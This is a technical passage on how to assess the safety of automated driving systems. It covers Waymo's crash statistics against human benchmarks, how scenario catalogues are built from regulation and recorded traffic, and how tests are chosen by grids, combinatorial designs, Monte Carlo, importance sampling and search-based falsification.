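At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles (2.713 × 1.09 = 2.96). Even a record of no deaths would have narrowly missed the 95% standard, because the zero-event formula gives a 5.2% chance of that record for a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance of such a fleet having at most one death would be 21%, so a record of one death would fall far short of supporting a claim that the fleet is safer.

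Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles, does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. For now it relies partly on simulated scenarios. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

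The expected three deaths are a rough figure. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would mean 3.6 deaths. Any national rate also mixes freeways and country roads with the city streets in Waymo's record. Awan reports that in the 50 most populous US urban areas, the rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. On surface streets alone, the rate is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston.

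The national rate is also based on deaths, whereas a fleet's record is based on its vehicles in fatal crashes, and a single death may involve two or more vehicles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in four of Waymo's areas. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have less than a 2% chance of having no more than one fatal crash over that distance, so even a record with one would be evidence that the fleet is safer. Whether the same record supports a claim about deaths can therefore depend on the choice of benchmark.

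### Crashes sorted by type

Waymo also divides its results by type of crash, which makes distance-based evidence more like scenario-based assessment. The table shows injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles and leaves out the smallest groups.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
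| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. The driver behind causes many of these crashes. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind 13 times, and a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead twice. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance because there were so few crashes.

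Teoh and colleagues took these roles from the operators' own descriptions of the crashes, which Jang found can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but a language model that read only the descriptions recognised seven of them. Jang therefore used the points of contact to analyse rear-end crashes. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle rear-ended them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The pattern in the IIHS study therefore does not depend on the operators' descriptions.

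Crash types also allow some comparison when an operator publishes no mileage. Jang sorted 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 into the categories of a national police sample and compared the mix. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. These shares do not measure how often an operator's vehicles crash overall. In apparent contrast to Jang's result on turning, a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang discusses, found that accidents were about twice as likely for automated vehicles as for human drivers when turning, but it included driver-assistance systems and used a different comparison.

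A car may have a low crash rate in one category because it rarely meets that situation, rather than because it handles it well. If a robotaxi's route planner avoided left turns across traffic, crashes on those turns would fall even if the car got no better at making them. To separate skill from exposure, an assessor must know how often the car met the situation, including the times it did not crash, which a crash database does not record.

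### New software, new cities and other firms

Waymo could collect these miles only after deciding that its cars were safe enough to drive without anyone at the wheel. It makes that decision for each new version through its safety case and other internal reviews, and later uses the crash record to check whether those reviews work. The record combines many versions of the software and hardware because separating them would leave too few crashes for each version.

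A large fleet can check a new version quickly for some outcomes. In March 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes according to Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have about three at their average rate. A large rise in injury crashes would show up within weeks. A claim about deaths would require driving 275 million miles on one version, which would take more than a year at that pace.

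New places raise a similar problem. The published comparison covers five metropolitan areas, but Waymo has opened to the public in Houston, Dallas and Nashville, is preparing for Denver, and plans to operate in London, Munich and Singapore. It is also moving its system to a new car, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. None of the cities in the comparison has appreciable snowfall, so the record contains no evidence about driving in a Denver winter. The good results elsewhere give some reason to trust Waymo's process for deciding when it is ready for a new city. Waymo must still explain in its safety case why that process would also catch problems that did not arise in the earlier cities.

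The record also doesn't show how safe Waymo's competitors are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo in San Francisco with Cruise, the General Motors company whose robotaxi dragged the pedestrian in the case described earlier. It found a higher crash rate per mile for Cruise's driverless cars, based on less than a million miles of driving. Cruise had published its own benchmark data from human ride-hail drivers. Most other operators publish little or no mileage, and NHTSA does not require it, so outsiders can count their crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage every month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

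Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with human supervisors on board. By July 2026, according to Electrek, its cars had driven about 380,000 miles unsupervised. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have one or two crashes worth reporting over that distance, so even a record of no crashes would prove very little. Tesla owners have driven much further with the company's driver-assistance system, but those miles reflect the combined performance of the system and an attentive driver. Crash counts that ignore mileage can make a system look more dangerous than it is. Tesla accounts for most of the driver-assistance crashes reported to NHTSA, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

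## How a catalogue of scenario types is built

A company releasing its first driverless car has no crash record to use as evidence of safety, so it starts from a list of the traffic situations the car will meet. Engineers can draw up this list in two ways. In the knowledge-based approach, they work out what could happen in the car's operational design domain (ODD). In the data-based approach, they search recordings of real driving for situations that recur. Most manufacturers need both, because recordings contain few rare events and experts overlook some situations.

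### From the ODD to a list of events

The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles gives a minimum set of about ten scenarios, including changing lanes, turning across traffic, entering a motorway, and braking for a cut-in or a crossing pedestrian. The manufacturer must consider those relevant to the vehicle's ODD, then generate further scenarios to cover other reasonably foreseeable critical situations. An appendix sets out how to generate them.

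Engineers first list the physical infrastructure, environmental conditions, road users and objects in the ODD, along with any limits on how the vehicle operates. Next, they combine the road users and objects with events, such as a cyclist crossing the road. Finally, they use the regulation's performance requirements and the country's traffic law to determine how the vehicle must be able to respond to each event. The examples below come from two tables that the Commission uses to illustrate these steps.

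| Road user or object | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The vehicle ahead slows down | Follow, decelerate, stop |
| Vehicle | Another vehicle cuts in | Yield, decelerate, stop, follow |
| Vehicle | An oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | Decelerate, stop, shift within or out of the lane |
| Pedestrian | Crosses away from a marked crossing | Yield, decelerate, stop |
| Cyclist | Rides in a cycle lane | Shift within the lane |
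| Animal | Moves into the lane | None given |
| Debris | Lies in the lane | None given |

The European Commission's first table contains 26 events of this kind, besides traffic signs and signals, but the second gives responses for only 16. The ten without a response include every event with an animal, debris or a stray object such as a shopping trolley. Both tables only give examples, so the manufacturer has to work out the missing responses. The tables date from 2022, and the Commission amended the regulation in March 2026.

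Each event can happen on different roads and in different conditions. With five road layouts, four kinds of weather and three levels of light, the 26 events would give 1,560 combinations. These are still functional or logical scenarios. The manufacturer chooses specific values later and has to support them with evidence such as traffic recordings and crash studies.

### The UN annex

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the UN rules of 2026 include an annex called "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". A behavioural competency is something the vehicle must be able to do, such as yielding to a cyclist. The annex therefore links the ODD to both required behaviour and scenarios, as the Commission's appendix does.

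The annex also covers animals in detail. When the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the rules count animals as road users, the experts who reviewed the proposal noted that the annex already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Some of the required responses may be more precise than the Commission's examples, which are only verbs such as "yield" and "stop". GRVA's *ADS* (2026), an amendment proposed in May, would set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in one of the annex's tables.

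The UN has not agreed on a shared catalogue to go with this method. In June 2025, GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, noted that there was no full consensus on the need for a scenario database (GRVA, 2025). By November, according to GRVA's *Scenario-based assessments*, countries were discussing a tool for sharing information instead. GRVA set up a task force for this purpose in September 2026. The terms of reference proposed in GRVA's *ESRI* would bar the task force from proposing a regulatory catalogue or individual scenarios for use in regulations.

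DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, warns that manufacturers might treat a safe response to every scenario on an official list as proof of safety, which would make the regulator responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. DGITM would use a list only as a check. If a manufacturer has overlooked a listed situation that falls within its ODD, the regulator has reason to suspect that the manufacturer has overlooked others.

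### Layers and disturbances

Engineers use a fixed structure to list the contents of an ODD, because they would forget things if they worked from memory. The PEGASUS project divided a scenario into six layers.

| Layer | Contents | Example for a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road layout and surface | Two lanes on a gentle bend |
| 2 | Traffic infrastructure, such as signs and barriers | A speed limit of 120 km/h |
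| 3 | Temporary changes to the first two layers | Roadworks that close the hard shoulder |
| 4 | Road users and other movable objects | A slower car moves into the lane ahead |
| 5 | Weather and light | Rain at dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A radio warning of a queue ahead |

The layers work as a checklist and let engineers change one part of a scenario while keeping the rest, for example by repeating the same cut-in with roadworks or in fog. DGITM (2022) also uses a layered description and generates scenarios by combining its entries. It recommends adding new entries when the existing ones cannot describe a situation encountered on the road. However, a layer model does not show which combinations are dangerous.

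ISO 34502, a standard published in 2022 for automated driving on motorways, starts from the driving task. It builds on work by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) and SAKURA, a Japanese research project with government support. To drive, a vehicle must perceive its surroundings, decide what to do and control its own movement. Engineers look for outside influences that could disturb each of these:

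- **Perception disturbances** prevent the sensors from giving a correct picture. Low sun may dazzle a camera, or a lorry may hide a motorcycle.
- **Traffic disturbances** are movements of other road users that require a decision, such as a cut-in or sudden braking. Engineers derive them by combining the shape of the road with the movements of the automated vehicle and the vehicles around it.
- **Vehicle-control disturbances** affect how the vehicle moves. Examples are a crosswind, an icy patch or a burst tyre.

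This approach lets engineers argue that the catalogue is complete, which a simple list does not. A radar signal can be blocked, weakened or reflected in only a limited number of ways, and only a limited number of vehicles can be next to a car on a motorway. Engineers can therefore work through the possible disturbances without having observed each one. The argument is weaker in a city, where people, bicycles and animals can approach from almost any direction.

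Testing each part of the task separately is also harder when a single AI model performs all of it. If low sun disturbs such a system, engineers may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and made a bad decision. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider whether these "end-to-end" systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

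### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The Commission divides scenarios into three classes. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable, non-critical interactions that the vehicle handles in normal operation. Critical scenarios involve very unusual conditions or limits of the system's abilities and require an emergency response. In failure scenarios, a component of the ADS or the vehicle fails, and the response depends on whether the vehicle can still drive safely enough.

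Engineers cannot assign cut-ins in general to one of these classes, because the class depends on the details of each cut-in. In the earlier concrete example, a car cuts in 30 metres ahead of an ADS vehicle that is 10 metres per second faster. To avoid a collision, the ADS vehicle must slow down by at least 1.7 m/s², which is gentle braking on a dry road, so the scenario is nominal. If the gap is 10 metres, it needs at least 5 m/s², and more once its reaction time is included, so the scenario is critical. The 30-metre cut-in may also be critical on ice, where the tyres might not have enough grip even for gentle braking. If the forward radar stops working during the cut-in, it becomes a failure scenario.

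People building a catalogue can find critical scenarios by making nominal ones more extreme, for example with a smaller gap or heavier rain. They can also analyse the system for weaknesses. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they take each control action, such as braking, and ask when it would be dangerous to perform it, omit it or time it badly. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, observe that this method can produce a great many scenarios, but only a small portion are edge cases.

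Failure scenarios depend mostly on such analysis, because recordings of human driving contain no ADS failures. If the vehicle relies on remote support, the Commission also requires scenarios in which that support fails.

### Finding scenarios in recorded driving

StreetWise, developed by the Dutch research institute TNO, is an example of the data-based approach. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe nine steps, from collecting data to monitoring approved vehicles. The first five produce the catalogue and its statistics. For a cut-in, they could work as follows:

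1. A car with sensors records its own movement and the positions of the vehicles around it.
2. Software tags basic activities in the recording, such as a lane change or braking.
3. The software searches for a pattern of tags. For a cut-in, another car must change lanes and end up directly ahead while the recording car stays in its lane.
4. For each match, the software calculates parameters such as the relative speed, gap and lateral speed.
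5. Analysts calculate how often cut-ins occur and fit probability distributions to their parameters.

For instance, if the software found 600 cut-ins in 300 hours of driving, the exposure would be two cut-ins per hour. The distributions might show that most gaps were longer than 20 metres and very few were shorter than 10. Expert lists and crash records don't contain this information.

In the next three steps, engineers generate test scenarios from the statistics, run them, often in simulation, and evaluate the results as a whole. After approval, monitoring data from vehicles in service may reveal new traffic patterns or scenarios that the engineers overlooked. The engineers add these to the catalogue and repeat the process.

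De Gelder and colleagues distinguish recorded scenarios from test scenarios because engineers have to simplify when they turn recordings into tests. For example, a standard test of automatic emergency braking has one car and one collision partner, although the real situation may have involved several other road users on a different kind of road. The researchers want auditors to check whether such simplifications are valid.

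The operational design domain (ODD) is distinct from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle actually operates. A catalogue from Dutch motorways might contain every scenario type that a vehicle meets in Spain and still give the wrong frequencies. The recordings also show how people behave around human-driven cars. If drivers learn that a robotaxi always yields, they may cut in closer, and the recorded distribution of gaps will be too favourable.

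### Crash records and shared databases

Crash records are useful because they show which situations lead to injuries. According to DGITM, NHTSA published in 2018 about 50 functional scenarios for testing automated vehicles, which it had derived from a 2007 analysis of the situations that preceded crashes in the United States.

These records mostly show where human drivers fail. An ADS can fail in situations that people handle with hardly any crashes. The robotaxi described earlier mistook the front half of an articulated bus for the whole vehicle, which few drivers would do. A catalogue based only on human crashes could therefore miss weaknesses specific to automated vehicles.

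Because no organisation can record every kind of traffic, Op den Camp and de Gelder recommend connecting scenario databases. Existing ones include StreetWise, the University of Warwick's Safety Pool, ADScene and scenario.center. Many databases cover only one country or region and use their own format. The European project SUNRISE developed a way to search several of them from one place. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the results represent an ODD, and a record of each search so that others can reconstruct it later.

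The databases must also agree on definitions. In the earlier cut-in example, the gap is the distance when the other car starts to cross the lane marking. The Commission's cut-in requirement uses the time to collision (TTC) once the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres inside the lane. At a lateral speed of 1 metre per second, the car reaches that point 0.3 seconds later, when the gap has shrunk from 30 to 27 metres and the TTC from 3 to 2.7 seconds. At 0.3 metres per second, it takes 1 second, and the TTC falls to 2 seconds. If two databases used different starting points, their combined distribution would show differences between cut-ins that came only from how they were measured.

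### Scenarios written by language models

Engineers can also ask language models to suggest situations missing from their lists and recordings. Hodge and colleagues review several such systems. One produces dangerous scenarios from crash reports and road diagrams. Another, SERA, looks for patterns in a system's failures and retrieves similar scenarios from a database. A third turns a written description of an ODD into scenes for the driving simulator CARLA. A second language model then corrects common simulation errors, though people may still need to make minor repairs.

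Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop, which keeps costs low and data private. They give a language model the safety requirements and a description of the system and its environment. The model generates a scenario, a second model criticises it, and the program refines it before running it in a simulator. Depending on the measurements from that run, the program then creates either similar scenarios around an edge case or a different kind of scenario. Finally, it groups the results to identify the conditions that caused problems.

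In simulation, this system produced more edge cases and found hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods. However, the scenarios were arrangements of obstacles and waypoints for an autonomous robot, so the results do not show how well the method would work for road traffic. A cut-in scenario is harder to write because the other drivers must move realistically and react to the vehicle under test.

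A high yield of edge cases means that a search is efficient, but those cases might never occur on a road. The second model may reject some implausible scenarios, but it could make the same mistakes as the first if both were trained on similar text. Language models are therefore more useful for suggesting scenario types than for estimating their exposure, which still requires traffic data.

### Gaps in the catalogue

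None of these methods can show that a catalogue is complete. DGITM acknowledges that its own approach to generating scenarios cannot verify that engineers have included every scenario they could reasonably foresee. Participants at its September 2024 seminar for public bodies and technical organisations thought of scenarios that were not in the existing lists.

Some situations are missing from both expert lists and recordings. The Commission's example covers a pedestrian crossing the road or walking beside it, but not a vehicle pulling over with a pedestrian underneath, as a Cruise robotaxi did. Experts might not have thought of that sequence, and even a large set of recordings would probably not contain it.

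Situations that are individually rare can be common as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 types of rare situation, and each occurs on average once in 100,000 hours of driving. A set of recordings lasting 10,000 hours would contain, on average, only about 95 of these types. Yet a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would meet one of the 1,000 about once an hour, usually one that the recordings had missed.

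Categories that are too broad hide important differences. "Vehicle ahead stops" includes articulated buses, but engineers who test it only with ordinary cars will not discover that the software loses track of a bus's rear half. Dividing the categories too finely leaves too little data in each. If an analyst divides 1,000 cut-ins by five vehicle types, four kinds of weather and five road layouts, the 100 groups contain an average of ten cut-ins each, too few to estimate how often the most dangerous gaps occur. DGITM prefers broad categories for official lists because they cover more situations, and leaves the manufacturer to find the most extreme cases within each.

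Detection errors can distort the statistics without changing the total. If the software finds 900 of 1,000 real cut-ins and also reports 100 that never happened, the total is still 1,000, but a tenth of the real cut-ins are missing. Sensors are more likely to lose track of a car in heavy rain or behind a lorry, so the database could contain too few cut-ins in the conditions that make them dangerous. To measure these errors, someone has to compare a sample of the recordings with the software's output by hand.

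Finally, separate scenario types do not describe what happens when events coincide. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* (2024), an earlier DGITM paper, found that the scenarios in the EU regulation mostly involve the automated vehicle and one other road user. Suppose a car cuts in while another follows close behind the ADS vehicle. Hard braking would pass a test with only the car in front, but it could cause a rear-end collision with the car behind. The Commission's 26 events form 325 pairs, and combining these with the road layouts, weather and light assumed earlier gives 19,500 cases.

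De Gelder and colleagues treat a drive as a continuous series of scenarios that may overlap, so a database of recordings could show that a cut-in and close following happened together. Engineers lose that information if they generate tests from the statistics of each scenario type separately. For complex scenes, DGITM recommends describing the whole traffic scene first and then adding the automated vehicle's manoeuvre.

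## How concrete tests are chosen from parameter ranges

A scenario catalogue leaves test engineers to choose the exact values for each test. For the cut-in, they must choose a relative speed between 0 and 15 m/s, a gap between 5 and 80 metres and a lateral speed between 0.3 and 2.0 m/s. They may want to find cut-ins that the ADS handles badly, so that developers can fix it, or to estimate how often cut-ins in real traffic would end in a collision. A method that is very good at finding failures may be useless for estimating how often they occur.

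Software can choose the values. With the tool built by Bartocci and colleagues, an engineer can specify that one car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another. The program picks a distance in that range, plans a drivable path for each vehicle and runs the simulation. It then checks whether the vehicles behaved as specified, and keeps only the runs in which they did.

### Grids

The simplest method is a grid, in which engineers pick evenly spaced values for each parameter and run every combination. Ten values for each of the three cut-in parameters give 1,000 tests. Six parameters give a million tests, which take about 17 minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Twelve parameters give a trillion tests, which take about 32 years at the same rate.

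Even the grid with three parameters leaves a lot untested, because its results show only how the ADS performed at 1,000 points. The gap values are 8.3 metres apart, and the two shortest, 5 and 13.3 metres, correspond to times to collision of 0.5 and 1.3 seconds at a relative speed of 10 m/s. The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions may lie between them, where the grid has no test.

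The share of grid tests that end in a collision is not a crash probability, because the grid contains as many 5-metre gaps as 80-metre gaps, although drivers rarely cut in at 5 metres. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction, with varying car speed, time to collision and road friction. Evasive steering avoided a collision in 81% of cases. That figure would apply to real emergencies only if the simulated combinations were as common on the road as in the tests.

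Engineers can run fewer tests by spacing them unevenly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, calculate how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid each possible collision. They leave out cut-ins that require almost no braking and those where no vehicle could avoid a collision, and they place tests closer together where the vehicle must brake harder. They assume that a vehicle that passes one test will probably pass similar ones, but use a narrower range of similarity for harder tests. From this they calculate how many tests they need for a chosen level of confidence.

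Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware, an open-source ADS. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to set realistic ranges for the gap and the relative speed, and generated 36 tests for a confidence level of 95%. Autoware passed all three runs of each test. Most of the 95% confidence comes from the assumption about similar tests. Taken alone, three passes of one test show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failing that test is at most 63%. The assumption can also be wrong, since in a separate simulation Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it.

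### Combinatorial designs

A combinatorial design needs far fewer tests than a full grid. Engineers choose a number *t* and make sure that every combination of values of any *t* parameters occurs in at least one test. If *t* is 2, the design is called pairwise. The table shows a pairwise design for the cut-in, with three values for each parameter. Each cell is one test and gives the lateral speed for that test.

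| Relative speed | Gap of 10 m | Gap of 30 m | Gap of 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

These nine tests include every pair of values for any two of the three parameters (relative speed, gap and lateral speed). A full grid would need 27 tests. The reduction grows quickly with the number of parameters. Twelve parameters with ten values each have 6,600 pairs of values. Each test contains 66 of them, so a pairwise design needs at least 100 tests. A standard construction covers all the pairs in 121 tests, compared with 10¹² for the full grid. For *t* = 3, 1,331 tests are enough.

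If the ADS fails whenever two of the chosen values occur together, at least one test in a pairwise design will reveal the failure. The design may not reveal a failure that requires three values together. In the table, a relative speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 30 metres occur together only with a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s. If the ADS fails at that relative speed and gap only when the other car's lateral speed is 2 m/s, none of the nine tests will reveal it.

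The guarantee also covers only the values the engineers selected, so combinatorial designs suit parameters with natural categories, such as vehicle type or road layout, better than continuous ones such as distance and speed. Like grids, they provide no estimate of how often failures would occur in traffic.

### Random sampling from traffic data

Engineers can use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how often cut-ins lead to collisions. They draw each concrete scenario at random from distributions measured in traffic, so common cut-ins come up often and extreme ones rarely. The share of simulated runs that end in a collision estimates the probability that a real cut-in would end in one, provided that the simulation and the distributions are realistic. Multiplying this probability by the exposure, the number of cut-ins per mile, gives the crash rate per mile from cut-ins.

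If the true probability is *p* and the engineers want a relative standard error of *r*, they need

*n* = (1 − *p*) / (*p* *r*²)

runs. For a probability of 10⁻⁵ and an error of 10%, that is about 10 million runs, which would produce about 100 collisions. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10%, they would need about 38 million. These numbers don't depend on how many parameters the scenario has, so twelve parameters require no more runs than three. This is the great advantage of random sampling over a grid.

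At 1,000 runs a second, 10 million runs take less than three hours, but simulations of complete driving software can be much slower. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated cut-in, with random errors in the truck's measurement of the other vehicle's position. Their 2,000 runs took 26 hours, and at that pace 10 million would take about 15 years without parallel computing. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision. By the zero-event formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that the collision probability in the simulation was below 0.15%.

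### Importance sampling

Most of the runs in Monte Carlo sampling are harmless cut-ins that reveal little. In importance sampling, engineers deliberately make dangerous cut-ins more common in the tests and then correct for this in the calculation. They draw each concrete scenario *x* from a new distribution *g*, called the proposal, instead of the traffic distribution *f*. The estimated collision probability is

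*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *w*(*x*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*)

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*, also called the likelihood ratio, is how likely the scenario is in traffic divided by how likely it is in the tests.

Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 combines a short gap with a high relative speed, and that 1% of these dangerous cut-ins end in a collision. If all other cut-ins end safely, the overall collision probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. If the engineers make half of their test cut-ins dangerous, they see a collision about once in 200 runs instead of once in 100,000. Dangerous cut-ins are then 500 times as common in the tests as in traffic, so they weight each collision by 1/500. The estimated collision probability is 1/200 × 1/500, which is again 10⁻⁵.

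The required number of runs is now

*n* = (E[*I* *w*²] / *p*² − 1) / *r*²

where E is the average over the proposal *g*. In the example, this gives about 20,000 runs for a 10% error, instead of 10 million. The number falls because collisions are more frequent in the tests and all have the same small weight. The perfect proposal would contain only cut-ins that end in a collision, in the same proportions as in traffic, and a single run would then give the exact answer. To construct it, however, the engineers would need to know the collision probability already.

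A poor proposal can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the ADS in the example has another fault, which causes a collision in about one in 50,000 of the apparently harmless cut-ins. The true probability is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 test runs are apparently harmless, so there is an 82% chance that none of them reveals the fault. In that case, the engineers will report about 10⁻⁵, a third of the true value, with a small margin of error. If the fault causes one collision, that collision will have a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a collision in a dangerous cut-in. This will raise the estimate to about 11 × 10⁻⁵, almost four times the true value.

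This estimator is unbiased if the proposal includes every cut-in that could cause a collision. Unbiased means that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true probability, so a manufacturer who runs the experiment once may still get an estimate that is far off.

One safeguard, used in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), is a "defensive mixture", which draws a fixed share of the samples from the original distribution. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2. This prevents extreme jumps but does not ensure that the tests reveal a rare fault. In the example above, the largest weight was already about 2.

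### Accelerated evaluation since 2016

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, were among the first to apply importance sampling to automated vehicles. (They are not the team behind the conservative Bayesian method described earlier.) They started with 403,581 lane changes recorded during ordinary driving in Michigan and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. For these they modelled the other car's speed, the distance to it and the time to collision.

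They used the cross-entropy method to find a good proposal. They simulated a batch of cut-ins, shifted the proposal towards those that led to a crash, and repeated this with the new proposal. The vehicle under test was a simple model of a car with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking.

Importance sampling explains only part of the researchers' speed-ups, because they compare miles rather than runs. To estimate the rate of conflicts, in which the cars came too close, importance sampling cut the number of runs from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, but the reported speed-up is about 2,770. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the lane changes and leaving out the average of 7.6 miles of driving between them.

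Importance sampling is harder in continuous traffic with many cars. Each car makes a new decision every fraction of a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the engineers altered. If they alter many decisions, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes unreliable.

Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by altering very few of the simulated cars' decisions. Nearly all the cars drive as people do, but at critical moments one may make a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in, with a probability set by a neural network. They trained the network only on these moments, which in one motorway simulation meant discarding 99.8% of the time steps. They rewarded it for making the crash estimate more precise rather than for causing as many crashes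 as possible.

The table shows the speed-ups the two teams reported. Zhao and colleagues aimed for an error of at most 20% at 80% confidence, and Feng and colleagues for a margin of 30%.

| Experiment | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: conflicts | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
| Crashes | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
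| Injuries | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |
| Feng and colleagues: simulated motorway | 190 million tests | 91,000 tests | 2,100 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million tests | 3,760 tests | 2,370 |
| Motorway test track | 25 million tests | 156 tests | about 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million tests | 117 tests | about 180,000 |

Feng and colleagues checked the motorway simulation against 234 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed in about one in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and one in 310 in the hostile traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. On the test tracks, where a real car reacted to virtual traffic, the same check was impractical because it would have required 25 million ordinary tests. The track results therefore rest on the theory and on a small number of runs, which might not reveal a fault that the hostile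 traffic rarely triggers.

The team also describes a training method that failed. The network gathered its training data with the same policy that it was learning. The resulting tests underestimated the true crash rate, even though the crash rate rose as training went on, which looked like success.

In October 2026, many of the same researchers published the Autoware study. Besides the 36 cut-in tests, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test site in hostile traffic. After weighting the results, they estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They had calibrated the simulated human drivers to match real crash rates, with 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulation and 3.00 in Michigan's records. Autoware received the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the estimate excludes sensor errors.

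This was easier than assessing a good driverless car. Ordinary random sampling would take about 33,000 simulated miles to produce 100 crashes at Autoware's crash rate, but about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The test also selects hostile moves based on predictions of how a human driver would handle them, as Liu and colleagues explain in Part I. It may therefore rarely create situations that people handle well and an ADS does not, such as following an articulated bus.

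The weights correct only for the difference between the test distribution and the traffic model, so if the traffic model is wrong, the estimate will be too. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in both how people behave and how often different situations occur. It presents a simulator, CrashSim, that uses records of real crashes to make simulated drivers behave more realistically.

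### Searching for failures

If engineers only want to find failures, they can let each result guide the next test. This is called search-based falsification, because the aim is to disprove the claim that the system is safe. For the cut-in, the loop has three steps:

1. **Test:** Run a batch of cut-ins with different speeds and gaps.
2. **Score:** Measure how close each run came to a failure, for example by the shortest distance between the cars.
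3. **Propose:** Create new cut-ins by slightly changing those with the worst scores, then return to the first step.

If a gap of 40 metres leaves the cars 20 metres apart at their closest and a gap of 30 metres leaves them 8 metres apart, the program will try shorter gaps next. Without a limit on the tests it can choose, it will end up with a gap of 5 metres at a relative speed of 15 m/s, where nobody could avoid a crash.

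The search produces a list of concrete scenarios in which the system fails in simulation. An empty list means only that the search found no failures in the time available.

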